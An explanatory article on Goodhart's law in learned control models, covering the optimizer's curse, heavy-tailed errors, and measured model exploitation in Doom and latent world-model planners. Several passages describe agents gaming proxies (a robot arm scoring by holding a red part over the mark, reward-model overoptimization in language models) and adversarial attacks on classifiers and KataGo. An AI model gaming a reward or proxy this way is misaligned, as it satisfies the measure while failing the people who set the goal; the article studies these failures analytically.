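# Goodhart's law in learned models: the trade-off between generalising and resisting exploitation

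## Goodhart's law and control with a learned model

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical measure tends to lose its usefulness once people base decisions on it. In a 1975 article on monetary policy in the United Kingdom, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its best-known wording in 1997, when she drew on a chapter by Keith Hoskin in writing about audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

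Goodhart's law applies to engineering as well as to policy. A controller is the part of a machine, usually a program, that selects what the machine does next. Some controllers learn a model from recorded data, use it to predict where each possible course of action would lead, and take the course with the best prediction. The controller is then optimising the prediction as a proxy for the outcome its designers want. No model learned from finite data is accurate everywhere, and a search for the best prediction tends to find courses of action that the model overrates. Researchers call this model exploitation.

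### Four ways a proxy fails

Proxies fail for different reasons, which call for different remedies. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four such reasons. They imagine a regulator who cares about a goal G but can observe only a proxy M, so the regulator accepts only states of the world in which M exceeds some threshold.

- Regressional: the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for high noise.
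- Extremal: selection pushes the system into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds.
- Causal: the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal, as when a teacher raises a class's marks by altering them.
- Adversarial: another agent with different goals works on the proxy. The standard example is a (possibly legendary) colonial bounty on dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras.

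The regressional and extremal forms matter most for learned models. Every fitted model has some error, which is enough to produce the regressional form, and Manheim and Garrabrant call this form unavoidable for any inexact metric. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, describes it as the easiest form to beat, since one can use Bayesian reasoning to discount a high score by the noise it probably contains. The two claims are compatible because discounting corrects the estimate but cannot show which of several high scorers was merely lucky.

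Extremal failure is harder to correct for because the size of the error changes with the optimisation. Manheim and Garrabrant trace it to two causes. First, the model may be too simple. A low-degree polynomial can fit the observed range well because the higher-order terms are small there, but selection then moves towards the region where those terms dominate. Second, the world may follow a different rule outside the observed range. Wind speed does this above a certain height, so even a correct model of the lower atmosphere misleads there. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal failure to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and adds that extremal failure is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply.

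The other two forms, causal and adversarial, play a smaller part here. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studies reward models, which are networks trained to score a language model's answers. In its experiments, causal failure would look much like the regressional kind, and adversarial failure would require a policy that actively manipulates the proxy, which the study's models were too weak to do. A planner searching through action sequences optimises only the score, although the damage it does can resemble an attack.

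### A robot arm and a block

Suppose a robot arm has to push a wooden block across a table to a painted mark. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020) reviews several robots that learned tasks like this, and its vocabulary is standard in the field.

The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next: the angles and speeds of the arm's joints, and the position, orientation and motion of the block. The controller often has to infer the state from cameras and other sensors. An *action* is what the controller chooses, here the motor commands for the next tenth of a second. The *dynamics* are the rule that determines the next state from the current state and action. For the block, they depend on its weight, the friction of the table, and the point where the gripper touches it.

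A *reward* is a number that scores each step. For this task it could be the distance between block and mark with a minus sign in front, so that closer is better. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Running a policy produces a trajectory, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards along it, usually discounted:

return = r₀ + g·r₁ + g²·r₂ + …

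where r₀ is the reward at the first step and g, the discount factor, is a number below one. With g at 0.99 the rewards that count appreciably lie within about 1/(1 − g) = 100 steps, which for this arm is ten seconds. That span is the effective horizon.

A *value function* estimates the return to be expected from a given state. It differs from the reward in looking ahead. Take two states in which the block sits 20 centimetres from the mark. In one the gripper is behind the block, ready to push; in the other it is on the wrong side and must first travel round. The rewards are equal and the values are not. If the dynamics are deterministic and the controller acts as well as possible, the value V of a state s satisfies

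V(s) = max over actions a of [ reward(s, a) + g·V(s′) ]

where s′ is the state that follows. Control engineers often count costs instead of rewards, and then call the value function the cost-to-go.

The equation requires s′, the next state, which a learned model can predict. A *dynamics model*, or world model, is a function fitted to recorded triples of state, action and next state. It can then predict the next state for combinations of state and action that may never have occurred. Some world models also predict the reward. Model-free learning instead learns a policy or value function directly from experience. Ibarz and colleagues report that model-based methods have generally needed less data. A model also carries over between tasks, since the physics of pushing stays the same when someone moves the mark. In one system they describe, a network learned to predict future camera images from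 the robot's actions. A person then picked an object in the image and a place for it, and the robot searched for actions whose predicted images showed the object there.

### Collecting, fitting, planning, acting

Learning and control form a loop. In *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning* (1996), Schneider described it in five steps: run the system with an existing controller and record data; fit a model; compute a value function and a policy from the model; run the new policy and record more data; and return to the fitting step for as long as performance improves. *PILCO* (Deisenroth and Rasmussen, 2011), a method for learning control from very few trials, uses the same loop but begins with random control signals instead of an existing controller.

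Within the loop, a designer can train a policy on rollouts, which are trajectories generated inside the model, and then run the trained policy on the real machine. Alternatively, the designer can use a planner, a search procedure that chooses each action at decision time by comparing predicted futures.

Most planners of this kind use model-predictive control. The planner looks a fixed number of steps ahead, say twenty, and finds the sequence of actions with the highest predicted return. Many designs add a value function to estimate the return beyond the last step. The arm carries out only the first action, or the first few, then measures where the block actually is and makes a new plan. Replanning helps because small errors compound. Ibarz and colleagues note that predicted and real trajectories can diverge quickly after a contact, even when each single prediction is good. They found that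 replanning helps limit this drift and helps the arm recover after the planner has exploited an error. However, planning can take tens of milliseconds even on a fast graphics processor, and the arm keeps moving during that time.

The planner still needs some way of finding a good sequence. If the arm has seven motors, a twenty-step plan is a list of 140 numbers, far too many to search exhaustively. A common choice is the cross-entropy method, which works by repeated sampling:

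1. Draw a batch of candidate action sequences, say 500, from a probability distribution, usually a bell curve for each of the 140 numbers.
2. Roll out each candidate in the model and add up the predicted rewards.
3. Keep the best few, say the top 50, and drop the rest.
4. Refit the mean and spread of the distribution to the survivors, and return to the first step with the new distribution.

After perhaps five rounds, the distribution has narrowed to a small set of similar plans, and the planner takes the best of them or their average. With these illustrative numbers, it has compared 2,500 imagined futures to choose one movement. Model error affects the choice of plan at the third step, where a candidate can survive either because it is good or because the model overrates it.

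A single learned model doesn't show where its predictions are unreliable. Deisenroth and Rasmussen illustrate this with a handful of recorded transitions and several quite different curves that all pass through them. If a designer picks one curve, its predictions away from the data are essentially arbitrary but are treated as certain. Their remedy was a Gaussian process, a statistical model that keeps the whole range of plausible curves and measures how widely they spread at each point.

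With neural networks, the usual substitute is an *ensemble*. The designer trains several networks, often about five, on the same data, each from different random starting weights and sometimes on a different resampling of the records. The networks agree where data are plentiful. They are likely to differ on a push against the corner of the block at twice any recorded speed, and the size of the difference serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data. Epistemic uncertainty is distinct from randomness in the world itself, such as the unpredictable way a rough table may scatter the block, which no amount of data will remove. Networks of the same design, trained on the same records, can also share a mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it may appear.

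How much this matters depends on whether the controller keeps collecting data with its own behaviour. In *online* learning it does. If the planner exploits an error in the model, the arm tries the plan, the block fails to move as predicted, and the next fit includes the failure. Ibarz and colleagues list this among their effective tools against exploitation, but it requires that failures on the machine are tolerable. Schneider had in mind a factory whose production line runs conservatively, so that the records cover only a small region of its possible operation. Its managers want a faster response but cannot risk losing much output while the controller learns. In *offline* learning the dataset is fixed and the controller has no further contact with the machine before deployment. An error that the planner has found then stays in the model, and the plan is first tested on the machine at deployment.

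### How the problem got its name

Control theorists knew the danger well before neural networks became common in robotics. The literature on "dual control", which Schneider summarises, divides a control decision into three parts: one that treats the model as perfect, one that adds caution where the model is uncertain, and one that probes the system in order to learn. His own contribution was to bring the cautionary part to flexible models learned from data. In a simulation of a cart balancing a pole, he traced the crashes of an incautious controller to the fact that the best path in the model ran far from the data. He concluded that a model's ability to predict its own ignorance where data are missing matters at least as much as its accuracy where they are dense. (The "exploiting" in his title refers to making use of uncertainty estimates, and has nothing to do with the later term.)

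Deisenroth and Rasmussen called the problem "model bias", meaning the built-in assumption that the learned model resembles the real environment closely enough. They thought it was one reason model-based methods had not been widely adopted for learning from scratch. Their term attributes the problem to the designer's trust in the model. The later term, "model exploitation", emphasises the role of the optimiser, which steers towards the places where the model is least reliable.

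In 2018, Kurutach and colleagues reported that policies trained inside neural-network models tended to exploit regions with too little data, and proposed using an ensemble of models to address this. The same year, Ha and Schmidhuber, whose paper *World Models* popularised that name, described policies that succeeded in a learned model of a video game by using strategies that failed in the game itself. In 2019, Janner and colleagues introduced a method that kept rollouts short to limit exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) cites Ha and Schmidhuber and Janner and colleagues for the term "exploitation". In the working definition of Ibarz and colleagues, exploitation occurs when the model is imperfect in some parts of the state space and the optimisation finds parts where the model is "erroneously optimistic".

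### Wrong dynamics and wrong rewards

Model exploitation is easy to confuse with reward hacking, in which the reward is at fault and the model's predictions may be perfect. Suppose the arm's reward depends on where a camera detects the block's red paint. If the gripper has a red part, the arm can get the full reward by holding that part over the painted mark and ignoring the block. A perfect dynamics model would only help it do this. Now suppose the reward measures the block's true position, but the model wrongly predicts that a hard knock on the corner will send the block sliding straight, when it will actually spin on the spot. A plan that relies on this knock will fail because the model is wrong, even though the reward is correct.

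Running the plan on the real table usually shows whether the dynamics or the reward is wrong. If the dynamics are wrong, the real return falls short of the predicted one, but if the reward is wrong, the two returns can match exactly even though the block is in the wrong place. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* makes the same distinction in its definitions, which define exploitation by comparing two dynamics models under one reward and hacking by comparing two rewards under one set of dynamics.

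A planner can exploit errors in both the model and the reward function, and Ibarz and colleagues say this happened with their image-predicting robots. The distinction between the two problems is also less clear when the reward is itself a learned function. A reward model fitted to a limited set of human judgements has errors for the same statistical reason as a dynamics model fitted to a limited set of pushes, so measurements on one can inform expectations about the other.

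### Two demands on one model

Suppose the arm's records contain only slow pushes through the middle of the block, because the old controller made no others. A model that predicts only the recorded pushes would be safe to plan with but nearly useless, because the planner could do little more than reorder them. To move the block faster or around an obstacle, the planner needs predictions for pushes the arm has never made. Schneider thought this problem was common, and that better modelling techniques improve control only a little when the data cover a narrow range of operation and wider data are hard to collect safely.

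A learned model is therefore useful largely because it can predict outcomes beyond its records, and Ibarz and colleagues give examples of models that worked for many objects and tasks after training on large and varied datasets. But if a model is equally confident about every conceivable push, including one at ten times any recorded speed, the planner can choose from an enormous number of untested pushes. A single large error in a push's favour is enough to make the planner choose badly.

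## Why optimising against a model selects its errors

Even if a model is right on average, the plans it ranks highest are disproportionately ones it overrates. The problem gets worse when the search goes beyond the region where the model has data, because errors there are larger and may not average out.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose someone estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate. Each estimate may be too high or too low, but all are unbiased, meaning that repeated estimates of any one option would average out to its true value. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the estimate for the chosen option is still too high on average.

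The proof is short. Write v(i) for the true value of option i and m(i) for the estimate of it. Let b be the option that is truly best, and c the option with the highest estimate. Then

average of m(c) ≥ average of m(b) = v(b) ≥ average of v(c).

The first step holds because c has the highest estimate in every repetition. The equality holds because the estimate for b is unbiased, and the last step holds because no option is worth more than b. So the average estimate for the chosen option is at least its average true value, and it is strictly higher if the errors can change which option comes first. The errors need not be independent or follow a particular distribution. The bias appears only because the choice depends on the errors, so the expected surprise is zero for an option chosen in advance.

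The size of the bias does depend on the distribution. Take n options that are all equally good, with independent Gaussian errors of standard deviation 1. The model's apparent winner is then simply the option with the luckiest error, and the expected overestimate is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard bell curve:

n × ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

where φ is the density of the bell curve and Φ the probability of a draw below x. This is a special case of the integral in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022). It comes to 1.54 for 10 options, 2.51 for 100 and 3.85 for 10,000. For a quick check, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, offer the formula (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, which agrees with these figures to within about 0.01. The growth is slow. *Calculating The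 Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives √(2 ln n) as a simple upper bound, and going from 100 options to 10,000 adds only 1.34 standard deviations.

The robot arm in the previous section compared 2,500 imagined pushes before each movement. If those pushes were equally good and their errors independent, the top score would be about 3.5 standard deviations too high. Neither condition quite holds. Similar pushes share errors, which lowers the effective number of independent samples. But the cross-entropy method samples each new batch around the highest-scoring pushes from the last one, so once it finds the edge of an overrated region, it moves further in.

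The bias shrinks when the options differ clearly in value. In *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”*, Smith and Winkler (2007) simulated a choice between three options with equally spaced true values and estimation errors of standard deviation 1. With no gap between neighbouring options, the expected disappointment was 0.85. With a gap of 1 it was 0.54, and the best option was chosen 73% of the time. With a gap of 3 it was 0.07. A fault in the original simulation had put the disappointment at a gap of 1 at only 0.22.

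Economists call a closely related effect the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) applies the term to the policy that performs best in a randomised trial and the investment strategy with the best historical record, and constructs confidence intervals for such cases.

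### A noisy model and a patchy one

An overestimate is harmless if the planner still picks a good plan. Whether the planner does so depends on how the errors are spread over the options. Two invented models illustrate this. In both, the true values of the options follow a standard bell curve, so a typical option is worth 0 and about one in forty is worth more than 2.

The *noisy model* adds an independent error, also drawn from a standard bell curve, to each option's true value. The *patchy model* has a one-in-1,000 chance of overrating each option by 10 and is otherwise exact. The table gives the expected predicted value and expected true value of the option each model rates highest.

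| Options compared | Perfect model | Noisy model, predicted | Noisy model, true | Patchy model, predicted | Patchy model, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 7.7 | 1.4 |
| 2,500 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 2.5 | 10.1 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 11.5 | 1.5 |
| 100,000 | 4.4 | 6.2 | 3.1 | 12.5 | 2.5 |

With the noisy model, half the predicted gain is real on average. Value and error have the same distribution, so given only their sum, each accounts for half of it on average. The sum has standard deviation √2, so the best of 100 options has an expected score of 2.51 × √2 = 3.55, of which 1.77 is true value. Searching more options increases both the expected true value of the one chosen and the amount by which its score is expected to exceed that value.

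With 100 options, there is a 90% chance that the patchy model overrates none of them, and the planner then gets the true best, worth 2.51 on average. In most of the remaining cases the model overrates one option, which wins because of its bonus of 10 but is worth 0 on average. The expected true value is therefore about 0.90 × 2.51, or 2.3. With 1,000 options, the chance that none is overrated is only 37%. Those cases contribute 0.37 × 3.24 = 1.19 to the expected value, and the cases with two or more overrated options contribute another 0.18, for a total of about 1.4. A designer who knew all this could stop the search near 150 options, where the expected true value peaks.

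The decline reverses after about 2,500 options because the errors are bounded. Among 10,000 options, the model overrates about ten, all by the same amount, so the planner in effect picks the one with the highest true value, about 1.5. Among 100,000, it picks the best of about 100. From there on, the planner does as well with the patchy model as it would with a perfect model and a thousandth as many options. This recovery assumes that overrated options are as varied as the others, which may not be true of real models. If every push the model overrates knocks the block off the table, a longer search only finds more such pushes.

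The patchy model is much better than the noisy model by the usual measures. Its mean squared error is 0.1, compared with 1 for the noisy model, and its scores have a correlation of 0.95 with the true values, compared with 0.71. It is also better for planning when there are 100 options to choose from, but clearly worse when there are 1,000.

### How the tail of the error decides the outcome

The patchy model does damage because its errors are rare but very large. The tail of a distribution describes how quickly the probability falls as values become more extreme. With a Gaussian error, an error above 5 standard deviations is about 110 times rarer than one above 4. If the probability of exceeding x falls as 1/x³, an error above 5 units is still about half as common as one above 4. Distributions like the second, whose tails fall more slowly than any exponential curve, are called heavy-tailed.

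El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy. They keep only the top fraction α of options ranked by M, then let α shrink towards zero. Most of their results assume that ξ is independent of G. When both are Gaussian, the correlation between M and G among the options kept goes to zero, but extremely slowly, and the expected value of G keeps rising. When G has an upper limit and ξ follows a power law, the expected value of G first rises, then falls back to what a random choice would give. When both follow power laws, the outcome depends on which has the heavier tail.

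Kwa and co-workers reach matching results with weaker assumptions about the shape of the distributions. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy as U = X + V, with error X and true value V, and select options for which U exceeds a threshold t. They prove two limits as t grows, both for independent X and V:

- If X is heavy-tailed (in a slightly strengthened sense), V has a finite mean, and the tail of V is sufficiently lighter than that of X, the expected true value of the selected options tends to the plain average of V. The optimisation achieves nothing.
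- If the tail of X falls faster than any exponential, and V has a finite mean but no upper limit, the expected true value grows without bound.

When the error is heavy-tailed, a very high total of true value and error is by far most likely to come from one enormous error and an ordinary true value. Enormous errors are so unlikely in a light-tailed distribution that a very high total requires a high true value as well.

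Kwa and colleagues also consider a penalty that keeps a policy close to a base policy, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the two distributions differ. If the proxy return is heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high expected proxy return at an arbitrarily small divergence. One way to build such a policy is to shift a probability of c/t onto outcomes with a proxy return above t, which adds at least about c to the expected proxy return. The divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of how rare those outcomes were under the base policy. With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t increases. This result does not require independence. It proves that such policies exist, but not that training would find them.

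It is unclear how far these theorems apply to a real controller, because they describe limits, while a planner compares a finite number of plans whose returns have an upper bound. Kwa and colleagues make the same point about language models, and treat an error as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and fits a heavy-tailed curve over its range. The scores they sampled from open-source reward models were consistent with light tails. For instance, 16,000 texts generated by one chat model received roughly Gaussian scores.

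Independence is the more doubtful assumption. With light tails and independence, more optimisation should always help, and yet *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* had found true quality declining under heavy optimisation. Kwa and colleagues think dependence between error and value is the likely explanation. They also show that it is not enough for the error to average zero at every level of true value. In their counterexample V is a standard bell curve, and the error has standard deviation 2 when V lies between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from mediocre options with lucky errors, so the expected true value stops growing. (They give its limit as 0. Working it through gives 1, because the better of the mediocre options need slightly less luck, but the conclusion is unaffected.)

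Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, calculate what dependence does in the Gaussian case. If the goal has variance a, the discrepancy variance b, and their covariance is c, then under strong selection the goal rises with the threshold m as

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m.

Setting a = b = 1 and c = 0 gives one half, as in the noisy model. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the true value varies more than the error, which guarantees that the fraction is positive. Without that assumption it can be negative. For example, if the error has twice the standard deviation of the true value and a correlation of −0.75 with it, the fraction is −1/4, so each unit of predicted gain lowers the true value by a quarter of a unit. Gaussian errors can therefore do harm too, if they are large and tend to be highest where the true value is lowest. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct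 a more extreme case with heavy tails, in which optimisation drives the true value to minus infinity even though the error has zero mean and the same variance at every level of the true value.

### Searching beyond the data

Large errors that are worst for bad options sound contrived, but extrapolation readily produces them. Let x be the speed of a push as a multiple of the fastest push in the robot arm's records, and suppose that the true score of a push is

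x − x³/10.

Faster pushes move the block further, but at higher speeds the gripper begins to slip and the block spins away. The best speed is 1.83, with a score of 1.22. The records cover speeds from 0 to 1, where the curve is nearly straight, and the designer fits a straight line to them. With plentiful data, the line is 0.91x + 0.02. Its error over the recorded range is typically about 0.01 and at most 0.03.

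The planner then picks the push speed with the highest predicted score. Because the line always rises, this is always the highest speed allowed.

| Fastest push allowed | Predicted score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.84 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 2.75 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 3.66 | −2.40 |

Twice the recorded speed is better than anything in the records, even though the prediction for it is much too high. This improvement is the benefit of a model that generalises. But the same line's prediction is highest at four times the recorded speed, which is the worst choice available.

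The error comes from the shape of the fitted curve rather than chance, so collecting a million more pushes in the same range would not move the line. A better fit to the records does not necessarily help either. A parabola fitted to the same range has a largest error there of only 0.005, one sixth of the line's, but at its peak, at 3.5 times the recorded speed, it predicts a score of 1.9 when the true score is −0.9.

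Extrapolation and selection also reinforce each other. In the noisy model, every option had the same amount of error, and a designer could correct for the optimizer's curse by halving every score, which removes the bias from the forecast but leaves the ranking unchanged. In a learned model, the uncertainty is larger away from the training data. Suppose a planner compares 100 familiar plans, whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, with 100 unfamiliar ones, whose errors have a standard deviation of 3, and the true values in both groups follow a standard bell curve. The highest-scoring familiar plan has an expected score of 2.8 and is worth 2.2 on average. The highest-scoring unfamiliar plan has an expected score of 7.9 and is worth only 0.8 on average, yet the planner almost always chooses it.

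Bayesian reasoning corrects this by multiplying each score by the share of its variance that comes from true value, which is 0.8 for the familiar plans and 0.1 for the unfamiliar ones. The familiar plan then wins. Smith and Winkler proposed a correction of this type, and Andrew Gelman recalls in *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) that an article he co-wrote, published a year later, also used hierarchical Bayesian analysis. The correction requires knowing how large the error tends to be for each option, and for a learned model this has to be estimated too.

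### Low test error gives no protection

Engineers usually judge a model by its error on test data, which is held back from training. The test data comes from the same source as the training data, so the test measures accuracy on the kinds of behaviour the old controller produced, which the planner replaces with its own.

The patchy model's mean squared error is 0.1 over randomly chosen options but 63 over the options that win a search among 1,000, because 63% of the winners carry an error of 10. Choosing the best of n random options can make any particular option at most n times as likely as before, so the mean squared error can grow at most n-fold. That limit still allows a large increase when a planner compares thousands of plans, and a search guided by the model's own scores can exceed it.

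Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turn this into a theorem for language models. In best-of-N sampling, a base model generates N answers and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. Huang and colleagues measure the reward model's mean squared error, ε², over answers from the base model. They then define a coverage coefficient C for any better policy one might hope to match: the average, over that policy's answers, of how many times likelier it is than the base model to give each one. C is large if good answers are rare in the base model's output. They prove that for any method of choosing answers there are cases in which it falls short of the better policy by at least

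¼ × √(C × ε²).

If the root-mean-square error is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the coverage coefficient is 100, the guaranteed loss in such a case is 0.25. A low average error therefore means little unless it is low relative to how far the desired behaviour departs from the data.

The theorem concerns worst cases, but Huang and colleagues also observed the effect in practice. When they used best-of-N sampling with one open-source reward model on a set of grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy first rose and then fell as N grew, while the reward model's scores for the chosen answers remained high. They prove that in some cases best-of-N must eventually get worse as N grows, although a well-chosen N can be optimal if the base model covers good answers thoroughly.

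El-Mhamdi and Hoang give an example closer to control, because the error lies in a model of how a system responds to actions. They simulated a recommender system whose user gradually acquires a taste for whatever the system shows. The designer's model of the user was wrong in only one parameter, which made it underestimate how quickly tastes shift. Across 100,000 random versions of the algorithm, scores from the designer's model had a correlation of 0.8 with scores from the true model. The version that the designer's model rated highest had a predicted score of 61,099 but a true score of 986, whereas the best available version had a true score of 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang acknowledge that one simple simulation cannot show that such failures are common. It does show that a model's scores can correlate well with the true scores over random candidates even when its top-rated candidate achieves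 almost none of the possible score.

### The comparison with adversarial examples

Researchers often compare model exploitation with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a machine-learning system fail. Szegedy and colleagues described them in image classifiers in 2013. An attacker starts with a picture that the classifier labels correctly, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the output, and adjusts the pixels slightly to push the classifier towards a wrong label. The classifier then mislabels the picture, even though it looks the same to a person.

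Attacking a network is mathematically close to planning. The attacker holds a trained network fixed and searches over its inputs for an extreme output, and a planner does the same when it searches over action sequences for the highest predicted return. The attacker need not be intelligent. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, points out that the "adversary" may be a simple optimisation process such as gradient descent.

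Results on image classifiers suggest that such weaknesses are hard to remove by better training alone. A leading defence at the time of the FAR.AI article classified 74% of unaltered test images correctly, but only 43% when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 4 steps out of 255. The article also describes an attack on KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human player. An opponent trained against KataGo won 97% of their games, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attack is relevant to planning because KataGo searches ahead using the exact rules of Go, so its errors are in its learned evaluation of positions and not in its dynamics. The attack still worked when KataGo examined up to 10 million positions per move.

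In *The Goodhart Game*, John Maxwell (2019) nonetheless argues that the comparison with adversarial examples is little more than an aid to intuition. An adversary searches for inputs that the system handles badly, whereas under Goodhart's law the system selects its own input to maximise something, and may or may not land on one of them. In his view, the two situations share only the fact that every imperfect model is wrong somewhere. Any classifier that makes errors is vulnerable to an adversarial search, which he illustrates with two classifiers whose mistakes are unrelated, one 99% accurate and the other 99.9%. If someone searches for inputs on which they disagree, the less accurate one will be wrong in about 10 cases out of 11.

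An attacker can use errors in either direction and has no use for inputs that the model gets right. Among the model's errors, a planner favours only overestimates, and truly good plans can rank alongside them. In the noisy model, the good plans rank high enough that more search keeps improving the results. Maxwell adds that a wide choice of actions can help, since a cautious system can fall back on the best option in its records. He concedes that this often fails, because what worked best in the records may have depended on circumstances that no longer hold, such as the position of the block being pushed.

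Planners are worse off in another respect. An attacker on an image classifier usually has to keep the change too small for a person to notice, but a planner can choose a push far outside the recorded data. This exposes it to much larger errors, although it also makes the departure from the data easier to detect.

Finally, carrying out an overrated plan reveals the model's error, which online learning can then correct. When a classifier accepts a doctored image, the error stays hidden unless someone checks the label. But each plan carried out exposes only the error that caused it to be overrated, and the next search may find a different error.

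## How badly learned models are exploited in practice

To measure exploitation, researchers need both the predicted and the true value of whatever the optimiser chose. True values are easy to obtain in a video game or a simulator and hard to obtain on a real robot, so the best measurements come from simulated tasks. The results range from a policy that was nearly perfect in the model but did no better than random play in the actual task, to a long search that did no measurable damage.

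### A Doom agent trained inside its own model

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent for one level of the video game Doom entirely inside a learned model of the level. The player stands in a room while monsters on the far side shoot fireballs. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to a limit of 2,100, or about a minute. An average above 750 over 100 games counts as solving the task.

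The model was trained on 10,000 games played at random. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and a second learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player was about to die. The second network output a probability distribution with several peaks, so it could represent distinct possibilities, such as a monster firing or not firing. The policy was a linear rule with 1,088 parameters, which an evolutionary search tuned to keep the player alive as long as possible inside the model.

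In early runs the search found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from ever firing. If a fireball began to form, the agent could make it vanish by moving in a certain way. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber attribute this to such policies visiting states far from the training data, where the model is wrong. They add that their policy could read the internal state of the predicting network, which is like giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

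Ha and Schmidhuber countered this exploitation by adjusting the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it draws the next frame from its predicted distribution. At a low temperature the model nearly always draws the most likely outcome, and raising the temperature makes it draw unlikely outcomes more often. A trick that depends on one particular error is less reliable when the model's response keeps varying. They trained a policy at each of five temperatures and ran each policy 100 times in the real game.

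| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the policies scored almost perfectly in the model but slightly worse than random play in the game. At 1.15, the model was harder than the game, and the policy beat the best score on the public leaderboard, 820. Added noise therefore made the model harder to exploit, but too much noise made it less useful for training. At 1.30, the fireballs moved so erratically that the agent could learn less from the model, and its score in the game fell.

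The result at the lowest temperature, 0.10, overstates how much search contributed to the failure. The monsters in the model never fired at that temperature, whatever the agent did, so almost any policy would have scored close to the maximum in the model. This was an ordinary modelling failure that could be found without an optimiser. The result at temperature 1.00, where the model samples from its distribution as trained, is a better guide to exploitation. The real score there was about a quarter lower than the predicted one.

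The table also shows why the remedy is hard to apply offline. A setting of 0.10 scores best in the model, but 1.15 scores better in the real game. A designer with only a fixed dataset has no scores from the real game, so they can't tell that 1.15 is better.

### Plans that get worse as the search goes on

The Doom table compares finished policies, so it cannot show whether optimisation helped before it started doing harm. Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested this in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* by carrying out a planner's current plan after every round of its search.

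Tian and colleagues tested latent world models that other groups had released. In these systems, an encoder network turns each camera image into a list of features, and the world model predicts how the features will change under a sequence of actions. The planner searches for the sequence whose predicted final features are closest to those of a picture of the goal. The distance between the two sets of features is the plan's cost. The main planner, the cross-entropy method, tried 300 candidate sequences in each of 30 iterations and kept the best 30 each time. Each plan had 25 actions. After every iteration, the researchers ran the plan in the simulator from the starting position.

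In a task called Wall, the agent has to pass through a door between two rooms. With a model called DINO-WM, the success rate over 148 problems peaked at 0.56 after 11 search iterations, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60. The predicted cost kept falling as the success rate dropped. The decline was much smaller on two other tasks with a model called LeWM. Success fell from 0.68 to 0.64 on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, and from 0.80 to 0.77 on TwoRoom, another navigation task.

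Tian and colleagues call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it does not. To compare planners, they count the problems that a planner's current plan solves after at least one iteration. The *adversarial rate* is the fraction of these that the final plan fails. On Wall, the planner solved 122 of the 148 problems at some point, but its final plan failed 64 of those 122, an adversarial rate of 52%. Much of this loss doesn't show in the success curve because the search was solving new problems while it lost old ones. For the same reason, stopping after 11 iterations recovers only part of the loss.

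Some of the thirteen combinations of model, task and planner below use a second planner, MPPI (model predictive path integral control), which weights candidates by their scores instead of keeping a fixed number of the best.

| Task | World model | Planner | Adversarial rate | Solved problems that the final plan failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | DINO-WM | MPPI | 68% | 75 of 111 |
| Wall | DINO-WM | Cross-entropy | 52% | 64 of 122 |
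| Reacher | LeWM | Cross-entropy | 47% | 64 of 137 |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | MPPI | 32% | 35 of 110 |
| Cube | LeWM | MPPI | 17% | 25 of 151 |
| Cube | LeWM | Cross-entropy | 16% | 25 of 152 |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | Cross-entropy | 14% | 15 of 104 |
| PushT | LeWM | Cross-entropy | 8% | 15 of 178 |
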